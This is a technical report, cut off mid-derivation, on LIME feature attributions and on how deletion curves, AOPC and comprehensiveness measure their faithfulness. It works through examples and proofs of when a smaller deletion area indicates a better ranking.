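# Faithfulness of LIME explanations measured by deletion curves: what the area under the curve does and does not show

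## What is a LIME explanation, and what would make it faithful?

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It gives a number to each word of a text, region of an image or column of a data table. The number is positive if the presence of that feature pushed the prediction up and negative if it pushed the prediction down. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and it is one of the most widely used tools of its kind. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) report in *Which LIME should I trust?* that 21,343 papers had cited it by January 2025.

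Researchers often check the weights in a LIME explanation with the deletion test. They remove features from the input, starting with the highest-weighted, and record how the model's score falls. If the score falls early, the area under the resulting curve is small, and many researchers take a small area as proof that the explanation is faithful to the model. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on what LIME computes and what "faithful" means.

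LIME is typically used to explain a classifier, a model that turns an input $x$ into a probability for each of several classes. It explains one class at a time, so $f(x)$ will stand for the model's probability for that class. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues gave a photograph to Google's Inception image network, which returned 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador", and they produced a separate explanation for each of these classes. Each explanation is a feature attribution, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines as a vector that distributes the credit or blame for one prediction among the input features.

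An attribution can seem correct to people and still misrepresent how the model made its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the prediction. They worry about a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is convincing but false.

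An explanation that is faithful but looks implausible can be quite useful. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. When it labelled a husky a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow, which was the classifier's actual reason, though a poor one. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw explanations and 3 afterwards. A test that asked people whether the highlighted patches looked sensible would have counted against this explanation, and Jacovi and Goldberg accordingly want human judgement kept out of any test of faithfulness.

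### How LIME produces its weights

LIME never opens the model. It feeds in altered copies of the input, records the outputs, and fits a simple model to the results.

LIME begins by dividing the input into features that a person can recognise. In a text these are the distinct words, and in an image they are superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour and brightness. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) ran the default segmentation algorithm, quickshift, on photographs from a standard recognition benchmark and got about 60 superpixels per image. With $d$ features, a mask $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ of ones and zeros describes each altered copy $x_z$ of the input, where $z_j = 1$ if feature $j$ stays and $z_j = 0$ if it is removed.

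Next LIME draws masks at random, and here the text and image versions part ways. For text, as Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe it, the program picks a number between 1 and $d$, all equally likely, chooses that many distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of each. It makes 5,000 such copies by default. For images it tosses a fair coin for each superpixel and paints the ones that lose in their own mean colour, 1,000 times over. (The 2016 paper greyed them out.)

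With 60 features, one copy in ten under the text scheme has six or fewer words missing, while under the image scheme only about one in 20 billion has six or fewer superpixels missing (both figures derived here). The image version therefore relies almost entirely on pictures with around half their content missing, plus the untouched original, which comes first in the data according to the lime software package's documentation.

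The model then scores every copy, and LIME weights the copies by their closeness to the original. The weight comes from an exponential kernel,

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is a distance between the copy and the original and $\sigma$, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight fades. Both analyses by Garreau and Mardaoui write $2\nu^2$ in place of $\sigma^2$, with a default $\nu$ of 0.25, and take $D$ to be the cosine distance between the mask and a row of ones. For a copy with a fraction $t$ of its features missing, that distance is $1 - \sqrt{1-t}$. Only the number of missing features counts, never which ones they are. A copy with a tenth of its features missing gets a weight of 0.98, one with half missing gets 0.50, and one with nine tenths missing gets 0.02 (derived here).

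The last step is the fit. LIME looks for the simple model $g$, the surrogate, that minimises

$$\sum_{z \in Z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(x_z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

$Z$ is the set of masks that LIME sampled, and the bracket is the difference between the model's score for a copy and the surrogate's. $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity. The surrogate is linear, $g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_d z_d$, and the coefficients $w_1$ to $w_d$ are the explanation.

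In the 2016 version, the penalty was a hard limit of $K$ nonzero coefficients. Solving that exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues chose $K$ features with Lasso, a regression that forces weak coefficients to zero, and then fitted those features by least squares. The current package selects features in a separate step and by default uses ridge regression, which penalizes the squared size of the coefficients. With 1,000 copies and about 100 superpixels, the ridge penalty is small enough that Garreau and Mardaoui set it to zero in their analysis.

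The LIME package sorts features by the absolute size of their weights. Users of the image version usually look only at the superpixels with the highest positive weights, often the top five. These two orders differ if any weight is negative, and a deletion test needs a single order.

### What the weights estimate

A coefficient from a regression on random masks is not an obvious quantity, and for some years nobody had worked out what the image version converges to. Garreau and Mardaoui showed that with enough copies the coefficients settle around fixed values, for which they give a formula. The formula becomes readable when the kernel is very wide, so that every copy has the same weight. The coefficient of superpixel $j$ is then

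$$\beta_j = 2\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(x_z) \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x_z)]\bigr),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over random masks. This is twice the difference between the model's mean output when superpixel $j$ is present and its mean output overall. Since the coin keeps each superpixel half the time, it also equals the mean output with $j$ present minus the mean output with $j$ absent (derived here), while the rest of the picture comes and goes at random.

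Suppose an image has two superpixels, the neck and the body of a guitar. A model outputs 1 if both are visible and 0 otherwise. The mean output is 1/4 over all four masks and 1/2 over the two that show the neck, since only one of those also shows the body. The neck's coefficient is therefore 2 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 1/2, and by symmetry so is the body's. The least-squares constant $w_0$ is −1/4, which gives the following predictions (derived here).

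| Neck | Body | Model's output | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 1 | 0.75 |
| visible | hidden | 0 | 0.25 |
| hidden | visible | 0 | 0.25 |
| hidden | hidden | 0 | −0.25 |

This agrees with a more general result from Garreau and Mardaoui, who studied a detector that fires only when a whole shape is visible. If the shape is spread over $p$ superpixels, LIME gives each of them a weight of about $1/2^{p-1}$ and all other superpixels a weight of about zero. They ran ordinary LIME five times on an image of a handwritten digit, and the weights matched this prediction. They also point out that the weight halves even if only a sliver of the shape crosses into a second superpixel, so a change in segmentation can change a weight by a factor of two while the model stays the same.

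In the guitar example, hiding the neck in the full picture lowers the output by 1, but adding the neck to a picture where the body is hidden changes nothing. The neck's LIME weight is the mean of these two effects, 1/2, although no superpixel has an effect of 1/2 in any of the pictures. The weight describes the neck's average effect across a population of half-masked pictures. That may be a reasonable thing to want, but it is easy to mistake for the neck's effect in the picture being explained.

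The formula is a limiting case, and ordinary runs depart from it. The mathematical guarantee that the coefficients have settled requires a number of copies that grows with $e^{4/\nu^2}$, a factor of about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default width (derived here). On the simple detectors, 1,000 copies gave good agreement, so the guarantee is evidently far too pessimistic there, but it doesn't show that 1,000 copies are enough for a large network.

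Kernel width can also change the sign of a word's coefficient. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the coefficient of the word "came" in one document against the width and found it negative near $\nu = 0.1$ and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose between such settings. Their wide-kernel formula for text differs from the one for images because the masks are drawn differently. Up to a constant and small errors, a word's weight in text is the model's mean output when that word is present, minus the typical mean output when some other word is present.

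A superpixel's weight also depends on the values that replace its pixels when it is removed. For a model that is linear in the pixels, Garreau and Mardaoui show that the weight is the sum, over the superpixel's pixels, of the model's coefficient times the difference between the original value and the replacement. If the model adds up pixel brightness and each superpixel is replaced with its mean colour, every weight is therefore exactly zero (derived here), even though the output depends only on those pixels. A deletion test that paints removed regions black measures the effect of a different change.

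### Three things called faithfulness

Sarpong and Commey write that faithfulness "has been operationalized in several inequivalent ways". For LIME, it helps to distinguish how well the surrogate fits the model, how well the explanation ranks the features, and whether it correctly describes the model's computation.

LIME optimises the surrogate's fit to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local fidelity, meaning that the explanation must match the model's behaviour near the input, and they suggest estimating it on the masked copies and showing the estimate to the user. The lime package returns such an estimate, the surrogate's $R^2$, which is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. In the guitar example, $R^2$ is 2/3, and the surrogate predicts 0.75 for the unmasked picture, where the model outputs 1 (derived here).

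A single fidelity score can hide a poor fit exactly where the user wants a good one. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines fidelity as agreement between surrogate and model under a stated distribution of inputs, so one surrogate can have a different fidelity for each distribution. Burger trained a small neural network on a synthetic two-class problem, picked 50 points where the network's predicted probability was between 0.49 and 0.51, and fitted a logistic surrogate around each from 3,000 random perturbations.

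The mean squared gap between surrogate and network was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.1094, about twice as large, within a distance of 0.3 from the explained point. Only about 4 per cent of the perturbations land that close (derived here), so the larger error there has little effect on the average. Burger fitted these surrogates directly, without LIME's procedure, and chose points on the decision boundary, so the factor of two can't be assumed to hold for LIME in general. The mechanism does apply to image LIME, which takes nearly all its evidence from copies with half the picture missing. A good $R^2$ on those copies is little evidence of a good fit on pictures with one patch missing.

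Most people who look at a LIME explanation never see the $R^2$. They see a ranking and assume the prediction depends on the top features. Faithfulness in this sense is a claim about influence, and a tester can check it by changing the input. In the version Jacovi and Goldberg call erasure, removing the supposedly most relevant parts should change the decision, and removing the least relevant parts should leave it the same. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes two measures of this kind that are common in language model research. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency is how well the prediction is preserved when only those words remain. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) ran a related check, which counts how many of the features a simple model is known to use appear in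 the explanation.

In the most demanding sense, which is the one in the definition of faithfulness, an explanation must reflect how the model reaches its output. LIME weights cannot do this in general, because very different models can have the same weights. If the guitar model is changed to output 1 when either part is visible, or to output half the number of visible parts, neck and body still each get a weight of 1/2 with a wide kernel (derived here). Only the constant $w_0$ differs, and LIME's pictures leave it out. Some behaviour cannot be expressed in terms of the features at all. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of present and absent superpixels can explain.

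Sun notes that no one can directly observe a model's decision process, so every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy with its own assumptions. Sun also reports that word highlights with high faithfulness scores were not necessarily good indicators of whether a language model had used the context it was given. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no explanation that simplifies can be strictly faithful, because simplifying always loses information. They would rather researchers report how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. That seems the sensible standard for LIME, whose surrogate is an approximation by design.

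A deletion test evaluates LIME's ranking of the features. Sarpong and Commey file the deletion area under "ordering quality", which fits the procedure, since the test takes only this ranking from LIME and never queries the surrogate. Multiplying all the weights by ten would make the surrogate's predictions nonsense but leave the deletion curve unchanged. The test also has no direct access to the model's computation, only to its outputs as more features are removed from the input.

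Even as a test of ranking, the deletion curve relies on an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg trace erasure tests to the "linearity assumption" that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. They state this assumption without endorsing it. The guitar model violates it because the neck's contribution depends entirely on whether the body is visible.

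## How is a deletion curve drawn and its area computed?

A deletion test requires an input, a ranking of its features and the ability to query the model. The version that reports an area under the curve comes from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which introduced a competitor to LIME for explaining image classifiers. Petsiuk et al. wanted to compare the two methods without asking people which heatmap looked better. Their algorithm takes an image, an importance value for each pixel and a batch size $N$, and runs as follows.

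1. Query the model on the untouched image and record the score of the explained class, $h_0$.
2. Take the $N$ most important pixels that are still in place and set them to zero.
3. Query the model on the altered image and record the new score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image has no non-zero pixels left.
5. Plot the scores against the fraction of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

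Pixels never come back, so each picture lacks everything removed up to that point. If the process takes $n$ batches, joining the scores $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_n$ with straight lines gives an area of

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{h_0 + h_n}{2} + h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_{n-1}\right).$$

This is the trapezoidal rule, in which each of the two end points has half weight. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, use the same weights when they restate the RISE scores. Deleting pixels in batches saves time. A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels and would need about as many queries if they were deleted one by one, whereas 100 batches of about 500 pixels need 101 (derived here).

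The algorithm does not distinguish pixels that the test has set to zero from pixels that were already zero. Read literally, it stops once every pixel is zero, even if it has not yet reached some of them in the ranking. If a photograph has a large black background that is ranked last, the curve ends early, and its last point still counts as 100 per cent removed.

Petsiuk and colleagues reason that removing the cause of a model's decision should change that decision. If a ranking puts the cause first, the score drops at once, which leaves little area under the curve. Their companion test, the insertion curve, instead adds pixels to a blurred image.

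Researchers usually call $A$ the "deletion AUC", for area under the curve. It is different from the better-known ROC AUC, which measures how well a classifier separates two classes. A ROC curve plots the rate of true positives against the rate of false positives as the decision threshold moves. A higher ROC AUC is better, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The two are easy to confuse because Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, has a ROC metric named "AUC", which compares an attribution's ranking with a mask of the pixels that ought to matter.

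### Five words, worked through

Suppose a classifier gives a five-word review a probability of 0.90 of being positive. The words contribute 0.35, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 to that probability, and with all five removed, it is 0.10. The words do not interact, so removing one lowers the probability by its contribution, whichever other words remain. The table shows the probability after each removal (all figures in this example were worked out for this report).

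| Removal order | 0 removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first (MoRF) | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Random, average over all orders | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Least relevant first (LeRF) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.66 |

For the top row, the end points average 0.50 and the four scores between them add up to 1.20. The sum of these is 1.70, and one fifth of that gives an area of 0.34.

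When words are deleted in random order, every word is equally likely to go at each step, so the average curve falls by 0.16 each time. It is a straight line from 0.90 to 0.10, and its area is the midpoint of those two values, 0.50. This equals the area under a ROC curve for random guessing only by coincidence. If the full review had scored 0.60 and the score had still ended at 0.10, the random-order mean would have been 0.35. A deletion area of 0.34 would then be barely better than chance, whereas in this example it is the lowest that any order can reach.

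Small mistakes in the ranking have little effect on the area. Swapping the two strongest words raises it from 0.34 to 0.36, and swapping the third and fourth raises it to 0.35. Swapping the last two leaves the area unchanged because they contribute equally.

### Only the ranking enters

Suppose three explanations of the same review give the words, from strongest to weakest, the following weights:

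- 0.35, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05
- 5, 4, 3, 2, 1
- −1, −2, −3, −4, −5

If the test removes words from the highest weight to the lowest, all three explanations have a deletion area of exactly 0.34 (derived here). The first set of weights matches the true contributions. The second implies that removing the strongest word would lower a probability by 5, which is impossible. The third has every sign wrong, so a reader would conclude that all five words counted against a positive verdict. All three have the same deletion curve because the test uses the weights only to decide the order in which words are removed.

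Shanklin and colleagues note that an attribution affects the deletion curve only through its top-$k$ sets, meaning the highest-ranked feature, the two highest-ranked features and so on. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) likewise opens its critique of the deletion and insertion areas by noting that they ignore the actual saliency values. This matters for LIME because its weights are regression coefficients, which users read as amounts. If LIME gives two words weights of 0.35 and 0.34, a reader will think that they matter about equally, whereas weights of 0.35 and 0.05 suggest that the first matters seven times as much. Both explanations get the same deletion area as long as they rank the words in the same order.

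There is some evidence that this gap occurs in practice. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) compared 15 attribution methods, not including LIME, on photographs. They measured both the deletion area and the correlation between the summed weights of random groups of pixel values and the drop in the model's output when those values were replaced. Two of their gradient-based methods had similar average deletion areas, 0.090 and 0.099, but correlations of 0.21 and 0.08, both of which are low. Judged by deletion area alone, the two methods would have seemed nearly equivalent.

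Rankings can also contain ties, as LIME's often do. If the user limits the explanation of the five-word review to two words, the other three all get a weight of zero and are tied. The area is then between 0.34 and 0.36, depending on how the program breaks the tie (derived here). The effect could be larger in a long text where LIME returns ten words out of several hundred, because nearly all of the curve comes from words that LIME has not ranked.

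### Pixel flipping, AOPC and comprehensiveness

Removing features in order of importance is older than RISE. Bach and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, tested their own explanation method on handwritten digits, in which nearly every pixel is either black or white. They stored black as 1 and white as −1, so they could "flip" a pixel by multiplying it by −1. They flipped the pixels with the highest scores first and tracked the mean prediction over the 1,011 threes and 983 fours in the test set. The mean prediction fell sharply, but it fell very slowly when they started with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero.

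Bach and colleagues called this analysis semi-quantitative and compared the curves by eye. They also noticed that flipping the highest-scoring pixels of a three turned it into an eight, so a flip can add evidence for another class as well as remove it for the original. They doubted that the method would work on photographs, where a grey box might hide a flower but would hardly hide a grey road.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the procedure to colour photographs and reduced each curve to a single number. They replaced square regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, most relevant first, and computed the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For one image it is

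$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\bigr),$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals and $L$ is the number of removals. The AOPC is the average drop in the score, so a high value is good. Samek and colleagues averaged it over 5,040 images from each of three collections and compared every method with a random-order control. The control proved its worth on one collection of scene photographs, where heatmaps based on the network's gradients did worse than random order. Without it, readers would have seen a positive AOPC and no sign that anything was wrong.

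Samek and colleagues had stopped after 100 regions, about 16 per cent of the image, and reported the area over the curve. Three years later, in RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues continued until none of the image was left and reported the area under the curve instead.

The AOPC and the deletion area carry almost the same information. As Shanklin and colleagues show, the mean drop equals the original score minus the deletion area, provided that both give the points on the curve the same weights. In the five-word review that is 0.90 − 0.34 = 0.56. The formula of Samek and colleagues gives 0.533, because it counts the two end points in full and the trapezoidal rule counts them half. If $m$ is the midpoint between the first and last scores, the exact relation is

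$$\mathrm{AOPC} = f(x) - A - \frac{m - A}{L+1}.$$

We derived this formula for evenly spaced removals and an area averaged over the range they cover. With 100 steps instead of five, and the same $m$ and $A$, the last term shrinks from 0.027 to 0.002. For a single input, the two measures rank explanations identically if both run until every feature is removed. If they stop early, the last score depends on how the explanation ranks the features, so the two measures can order explanations with similar scores differently. Converting a published average also requires the model's mean score on the untouched inputs, which a table of results may not include.

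In research on text, the corresponding measure is comprehensiveness. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer, wrote it as

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r),$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted words $r$. It corresponds to a single point on the deletion curve. In the five-word review, highlighting the two strongest words gives 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60.

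LIME gives every word a weight but doesn't specify how many words to highlight. DeYoung and colleagues first used the average number of words that people had marked in the dataset. Because this is a single arbitrary cut-off, they also removed the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn, averaged the drops, and borrowed the name AOPC for the result. They describe it as a score for "a particular token ordering", where tokens are the words or word pieces that a model takes as input.

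The averages are not interchangeable with those for images, though. The formula has six terms, apparently because it starts with the untouched input, as the one for images does. If so, four of the six terms come from texts with at most a tenth of their words missing (derived here). In a RISE deletion area, that first tenth of the curve gets about a tenth of the weight. The text version therefore depends far more on the few highest-ranked words, and the lower-ranked half of the words is never removed.

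### What a deletion score has to be published with

Researchers who use the same model, input and ranking can still report very different scores. Each row below gives the score for the same most-relevant-first curve for the five-word review, with one step of the calculation changed (derived here).

| How the score is computed | Result |
|---|---|
| Trapezoidal area over the whole curve | 0.34 |
| Plain mean of all six scores | 0.367 |
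| Plain mean without the untouched review | 0.26 |
| Words removed in batches of two, two and one | 0.355 |
| All five words removed in one batch | 0.50 |
| Stop after two words, average over that range | 0.575 |
| Stop after two words, no division by the range | 0.23 |
| Probabilities converted to log-odds | −0.75 |

The batch size matters because the curve doesn't reflect the order of removals within a batch. If the tester removes all five words at once, every ranking scores 0.50. For LIME on images, the tester must also choose what to remove at each step. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in deep learning–based detection of aortic elongation*, a study of chest X-rays, the researchers zeroed whole segments when they tested LIME but single pixels when they tested Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method. If a tester uses a LIME heatmap to remove pixels in batches, all the pixels in a superpixel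 share one weight, so the tie-breaking rule decides which go first. Kavak and Wachinger break ties row by row from the top. With 60 superpixels and 100 batches, that rule would often remove the upper part of a superpixel and leave the lower part (derived here), producing a kind of image that LIME never sampled.

Stopping points vary widely. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) remove at most 15 per cent of the pixels, because they worry that heavily masked pictures no longer resemble the model's training data. Their score is a plain mean that leaves out the untouched image, as in the third row of the table. Stopping early tests only the top of the ranking. It also makes the score look worse for the same explanation, as in the rise from 0.34 to 0.575.

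Anyone reporting a deletion curve also has to state which model output it tracks. RISE uses the probability of the class. Gevaert and colleagues use the logit, the network's raw score for the class before conversion to a probability. Logits can be negative, so the area under the curve can be too. Kavak and Wachinger compute their attributions for the logit but draw their deletion curves with the probability, so the explanation and the test concern different quantities. LIME as described above explains a probability, so a probability curve is the natural match. The interpretation of the score also depends on the performance measure the user chooses, according to deel-ai's software documentation, *Deletion*. With accuracy, a good explanation makes the curve fall quickly, whereas with an error measure it would make the curve rise.

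Papers also differ in how they replace the removed features. Bach and colleagues reversed the pixel, Samek and colleagues inserted random values and repeated the process ten times to average out the randomness, and RISE used zeros. Kavak and Wachinger inserted the average colour of the training images. DeYoung and colleagues deleted the words without replacing them. A deletion area published without this detail cannot be reproduced, because the replacement determines the model's input at every point after the first.

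Published scores are nearly always averages over many inputs, and researchers must choose which inputs to include and which class's score to track. Samek and colleagues tracked the class the network predicted, whether or not it was correct. Kavak and Wachinger keep only images that the model classified correctly, so their averages leave out mistakes such as a husky labelled as a wolf, which are often the predictions people most want LIME to explain.

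## When does a smaller area mean a better explanation?

The usual reading of the deletion area rests on the argument behind RISE that removing the cause of a decision should change the decision. Petsiuk and colleagues call deletion and insertion "causal metrics" for this reason. At the time, researchers often judged heatmaps by comparing them with boxes people had drawn around objects. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a network may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it. A heatmap that highlights the road would then be correct, but it would score lower because the road lies outside the box. In a deletion test, the tester removes the road and checks whether the network's score for "car" falls.

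Jacovi and Goldberg give a more general reason for leaving people out of the evaluation. If people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it, they wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to the model's errors, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. A deletion test would expose this, since removing random words lowers the score no faster than chance. They also want tests of faithfulness to work on wrong predictions as well as right ones, which rules out any test that needs the correct answer but allows deletion curves, since these need only the model's own scores.

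This argument is good if "cause" means a cause of the model's output. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions are causal effects only under certain assumptions about how the data arose. Researchers rarely state these assumptions. Painting over the road may lower the score for "car", but this shows only how the network responds to the image.

### What the argument takes for granted

It is a long way from "removing a cause changes the effect" to "a smaller area means a more faithful explanation". The inference needs at least these premises:

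1. Removing a feature takes away its evidence and adds no new evidence.
2. The model handles a damaged input much as it handles an ordinary one, so a lower score reflects the missing evidence.
3. The features have a single order of importance, which stays the same as other features disappear.
4. LIME and the tester remove features in the same way.
5. The areas under comparison come from the same model, input and scoring procedure.
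6. An explanation that ranks the features correctly is a faithful one.

Petsiuk and colleagues discuss the danger of adding evidence and acknowledge that every way of removing pixels has drawbacks. Papers that report deletion areas mostly leave the other premises unstated. However, there is a class of models whose features have a single order of importance, and LIME provably finds it.

### Additive models

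Suppose that removing feature $j$ lowers the score by a fixed amount $e_j$, whichever other features remain. The five-word review was a model of this kind. Write $e_{(i)}$ for the effect of the feature that the tester removes at step $i$. That removal lowers the curve at step $i$ and at every later step, so early removals count for more. With the trapezoidal rule, the area is

$$A = f(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(n - i + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)e_{(i)}.$$

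Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, derive the same kind of weighted sum for a plain total of the scores. The version above is this report's own rescaling to match the deletion area. In the five-word review, the multipliers are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The weighted effects add up to 0.56, so the area is 0.90 − 0.56 = 0.34.

Removing features from the largest effect to the smallest therefore gives the smallest area. In any order not sorted this way, some weaker feature is removed immediately before a stronger one, and swapping the two reduces the area by the difference between their effects, divided by $n$. The sorted order also gives the smallest area if the tester stops early. After $k$ removals it has removed the $k$ largest effects, so its curve is never above the curve for another order.

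In practice researchers compare two imperfect rankings, and they want to know whether the one with the smaller area is better. For additive models it is, in a precise sense. Hama and colleagues also measure the area between the curve and the straight line from its first point to its last. Rearranging their formula for deletion (derived here) gives

$$A = m + \operatorname{Cov}\bigl(i,\, e_{(i)}\bigr),$$

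where $m$ is the midpoint of the first and last scores and the covariance is between a feature's position in the removal order and its effect. For a given input, the spread of the positions and the spread of the effects are fixed. The area therefore depends only on the correlation between position and effect, and a smaller area means that stronger features tend to go earlier. In the five-word review, this correlation is −0.94 for the best order and +0.94 for the reverse (derived here).

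Two rankings can have the same area but contain different mistakes. Suppose one explanation of the review swaps the two strongest words, and another ranks those two correctly but puts the third-strongest word last. Both have an area of 0.36 (derived here), but someone who looks at just the top word would be misled only by the first.

The argument holds under a weaker condition than additivity. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) define the best set of features to keep at each size as the one that best preserves the model's output. They prove that if each best set contains all the smaller ones, the ranking with the best area gives the best set at every size. The same reasoning applies to the sets whose removal does the most damage (derived here). If those sets are nested, a ranking that minimises the deletion area identifies the most damaging single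 feature, the most damaging pair, and so on.

Møller and colleagues concede that this nesting is "arguably unrealistic for many real world models", but reply that anyone who draws a single heatmap already assumes it, since without nesting one would need a separate map for each number of features. That seems right, but it doesn't justify the deletion area, because where nesting fails, the heatmap and the test both rest on the same mistaken assumption.

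### LIME on a linear image model

So far the proof concerns the best order, and nothing in it guarantees that LIME will find that order. For a model that is linear in the pixels, it does. The weight that Garreau and Mardaoui derived for this case is, in symbols,

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(\xi_u - \bar{\xi}_u),$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in the superpixel, $\lambda_u$ is the model's coefficient for pixel $u$, $\xi_u$ is the pixel's original value and $\bar{\xi}_u$ is the value that LIME puts in its place. This is exactly how much the score drops when someone replaces that superpixel with LIME's own replacement values. The drops add up across superpixels, so the model is additive in LIME's features, and removing superpixels from the highest weight to the lowest gives the smallest possible area.

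Garreau and Mardaoui illustrate the formula with a handwritten digit and a linear model whose coefficients grow towards the lower right corner. One superpixel in that corner contains only black pixels. They ran LIME five times with black as the replacement, and this superpixel got a weight of zero despite the model's large coefficients there. Painting it black in a deletion test would also leave the model's output unchanged.

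The kernel width doesn't appear in the formula, so LIME's arbitrary choice of neighbourhood doesn't affect the explanation here. LIME also doesn't need many masked copies, because a linear surrogate can reproduce a linear model exactly. Ordinary least squares recovers the weights once the masks vary enough to determine them, which can take as few as $d + 1$ copies for $d$ superpixels (derived here).

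The removal order must use the sign of each weight. Sorting by absolute size, as the lime package does, would remove a superpixel with a weight of −0.3 before one with a weight of 0.2, even though removing the negative one raises the score.

### From scores to probabilities

A classifier's probability cannot be linear in the pixels over an unlimited range, because it has to stay between 0 and 1. Logistic regression deals with this by adding up evidence on another scale, the log-odds, which is the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and then converting the total to a probability. More generally, suppose that

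$$f(x_z) = h\bigl(\gamma_0 + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_d z_d\bigr),$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if feature $j$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $\gamma_j$ is its contribution, and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. Removing the largest contributions first leaves the smallest possible total at every step. Since $h$ is increasing, it also leaves the smallest possible score, so this order minimises the area.

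Suppose an image has three superpixels that contribute 3, 2 and 1 to the log-odds, and the log-odds are −3 when all three are missing. The probability starts at 0.95. Removing the superpixels from largest contribution to smallest lowers it to 0.50, then 0.12, then 0.05, which gives an area of 0.37. The reverse order gives an area of 0.63 (both areas derived here).

The probabilities in this example are not additive. Removing the second superpixel lowers the probability by 0.22 when the picture is intact, but by 0.38 when the first superpixel is already gone. The two superpixels therefore interact, yet the best order of removal stays the same. The favourable case includes interactions like this one, which come only from the curve $h$. Other interactions can change which feature matters more as superpixels are removed, and then the proof no longer applies.

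Hama and colleagues prove the result for a ranking by Shapley values, a game-theory method of sharing out credit. Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, describe a feature's Shapley value as the change in the output when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added one at a time. In the 2022 paper, Hama and colleagues show that these values have the same order as the contributions $\gamma_j$ when $h$ is increasing. They then swap two neighbouring features in an arbitrary order, which changes only one point on the curve. They work with insertion, where a larger area is better, and putting the larger contribution first always raises that point. For deletion, it lowers the point. Their result covers logistic regression, naive Bayes and log-linear models.

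### Why LIME finds the same order

LIME weights are not Shapley values, so LIME needs a proof of its own. Garreau and Mardaoui's general formula for the weights is hard to interpret because every superpixel enters into every weight. Most of it cancels, however, when one weight is subtracted from another (derived here):

$$\beta_j - \beta_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi\,(z_j - z_k)\,f(x_z)\bigr]}{\alpha_1 - \alpha_2}.$$

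Here $\pi$ is the kernel weight of a masked copy, $\alpha_1$ is the average of $\pi z_j$, and $\alpha_2$ is the average of $\pi z_j z_k$. The difference $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2$ is the average over all copies of a quantity that equals $\pi$ when a copy shows superpixel $j$ and hides superpixel $k$, and zero otherwise. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that this difference is positive, so the sign of $\beta_j - \beta_k$ depends only on the numerator.

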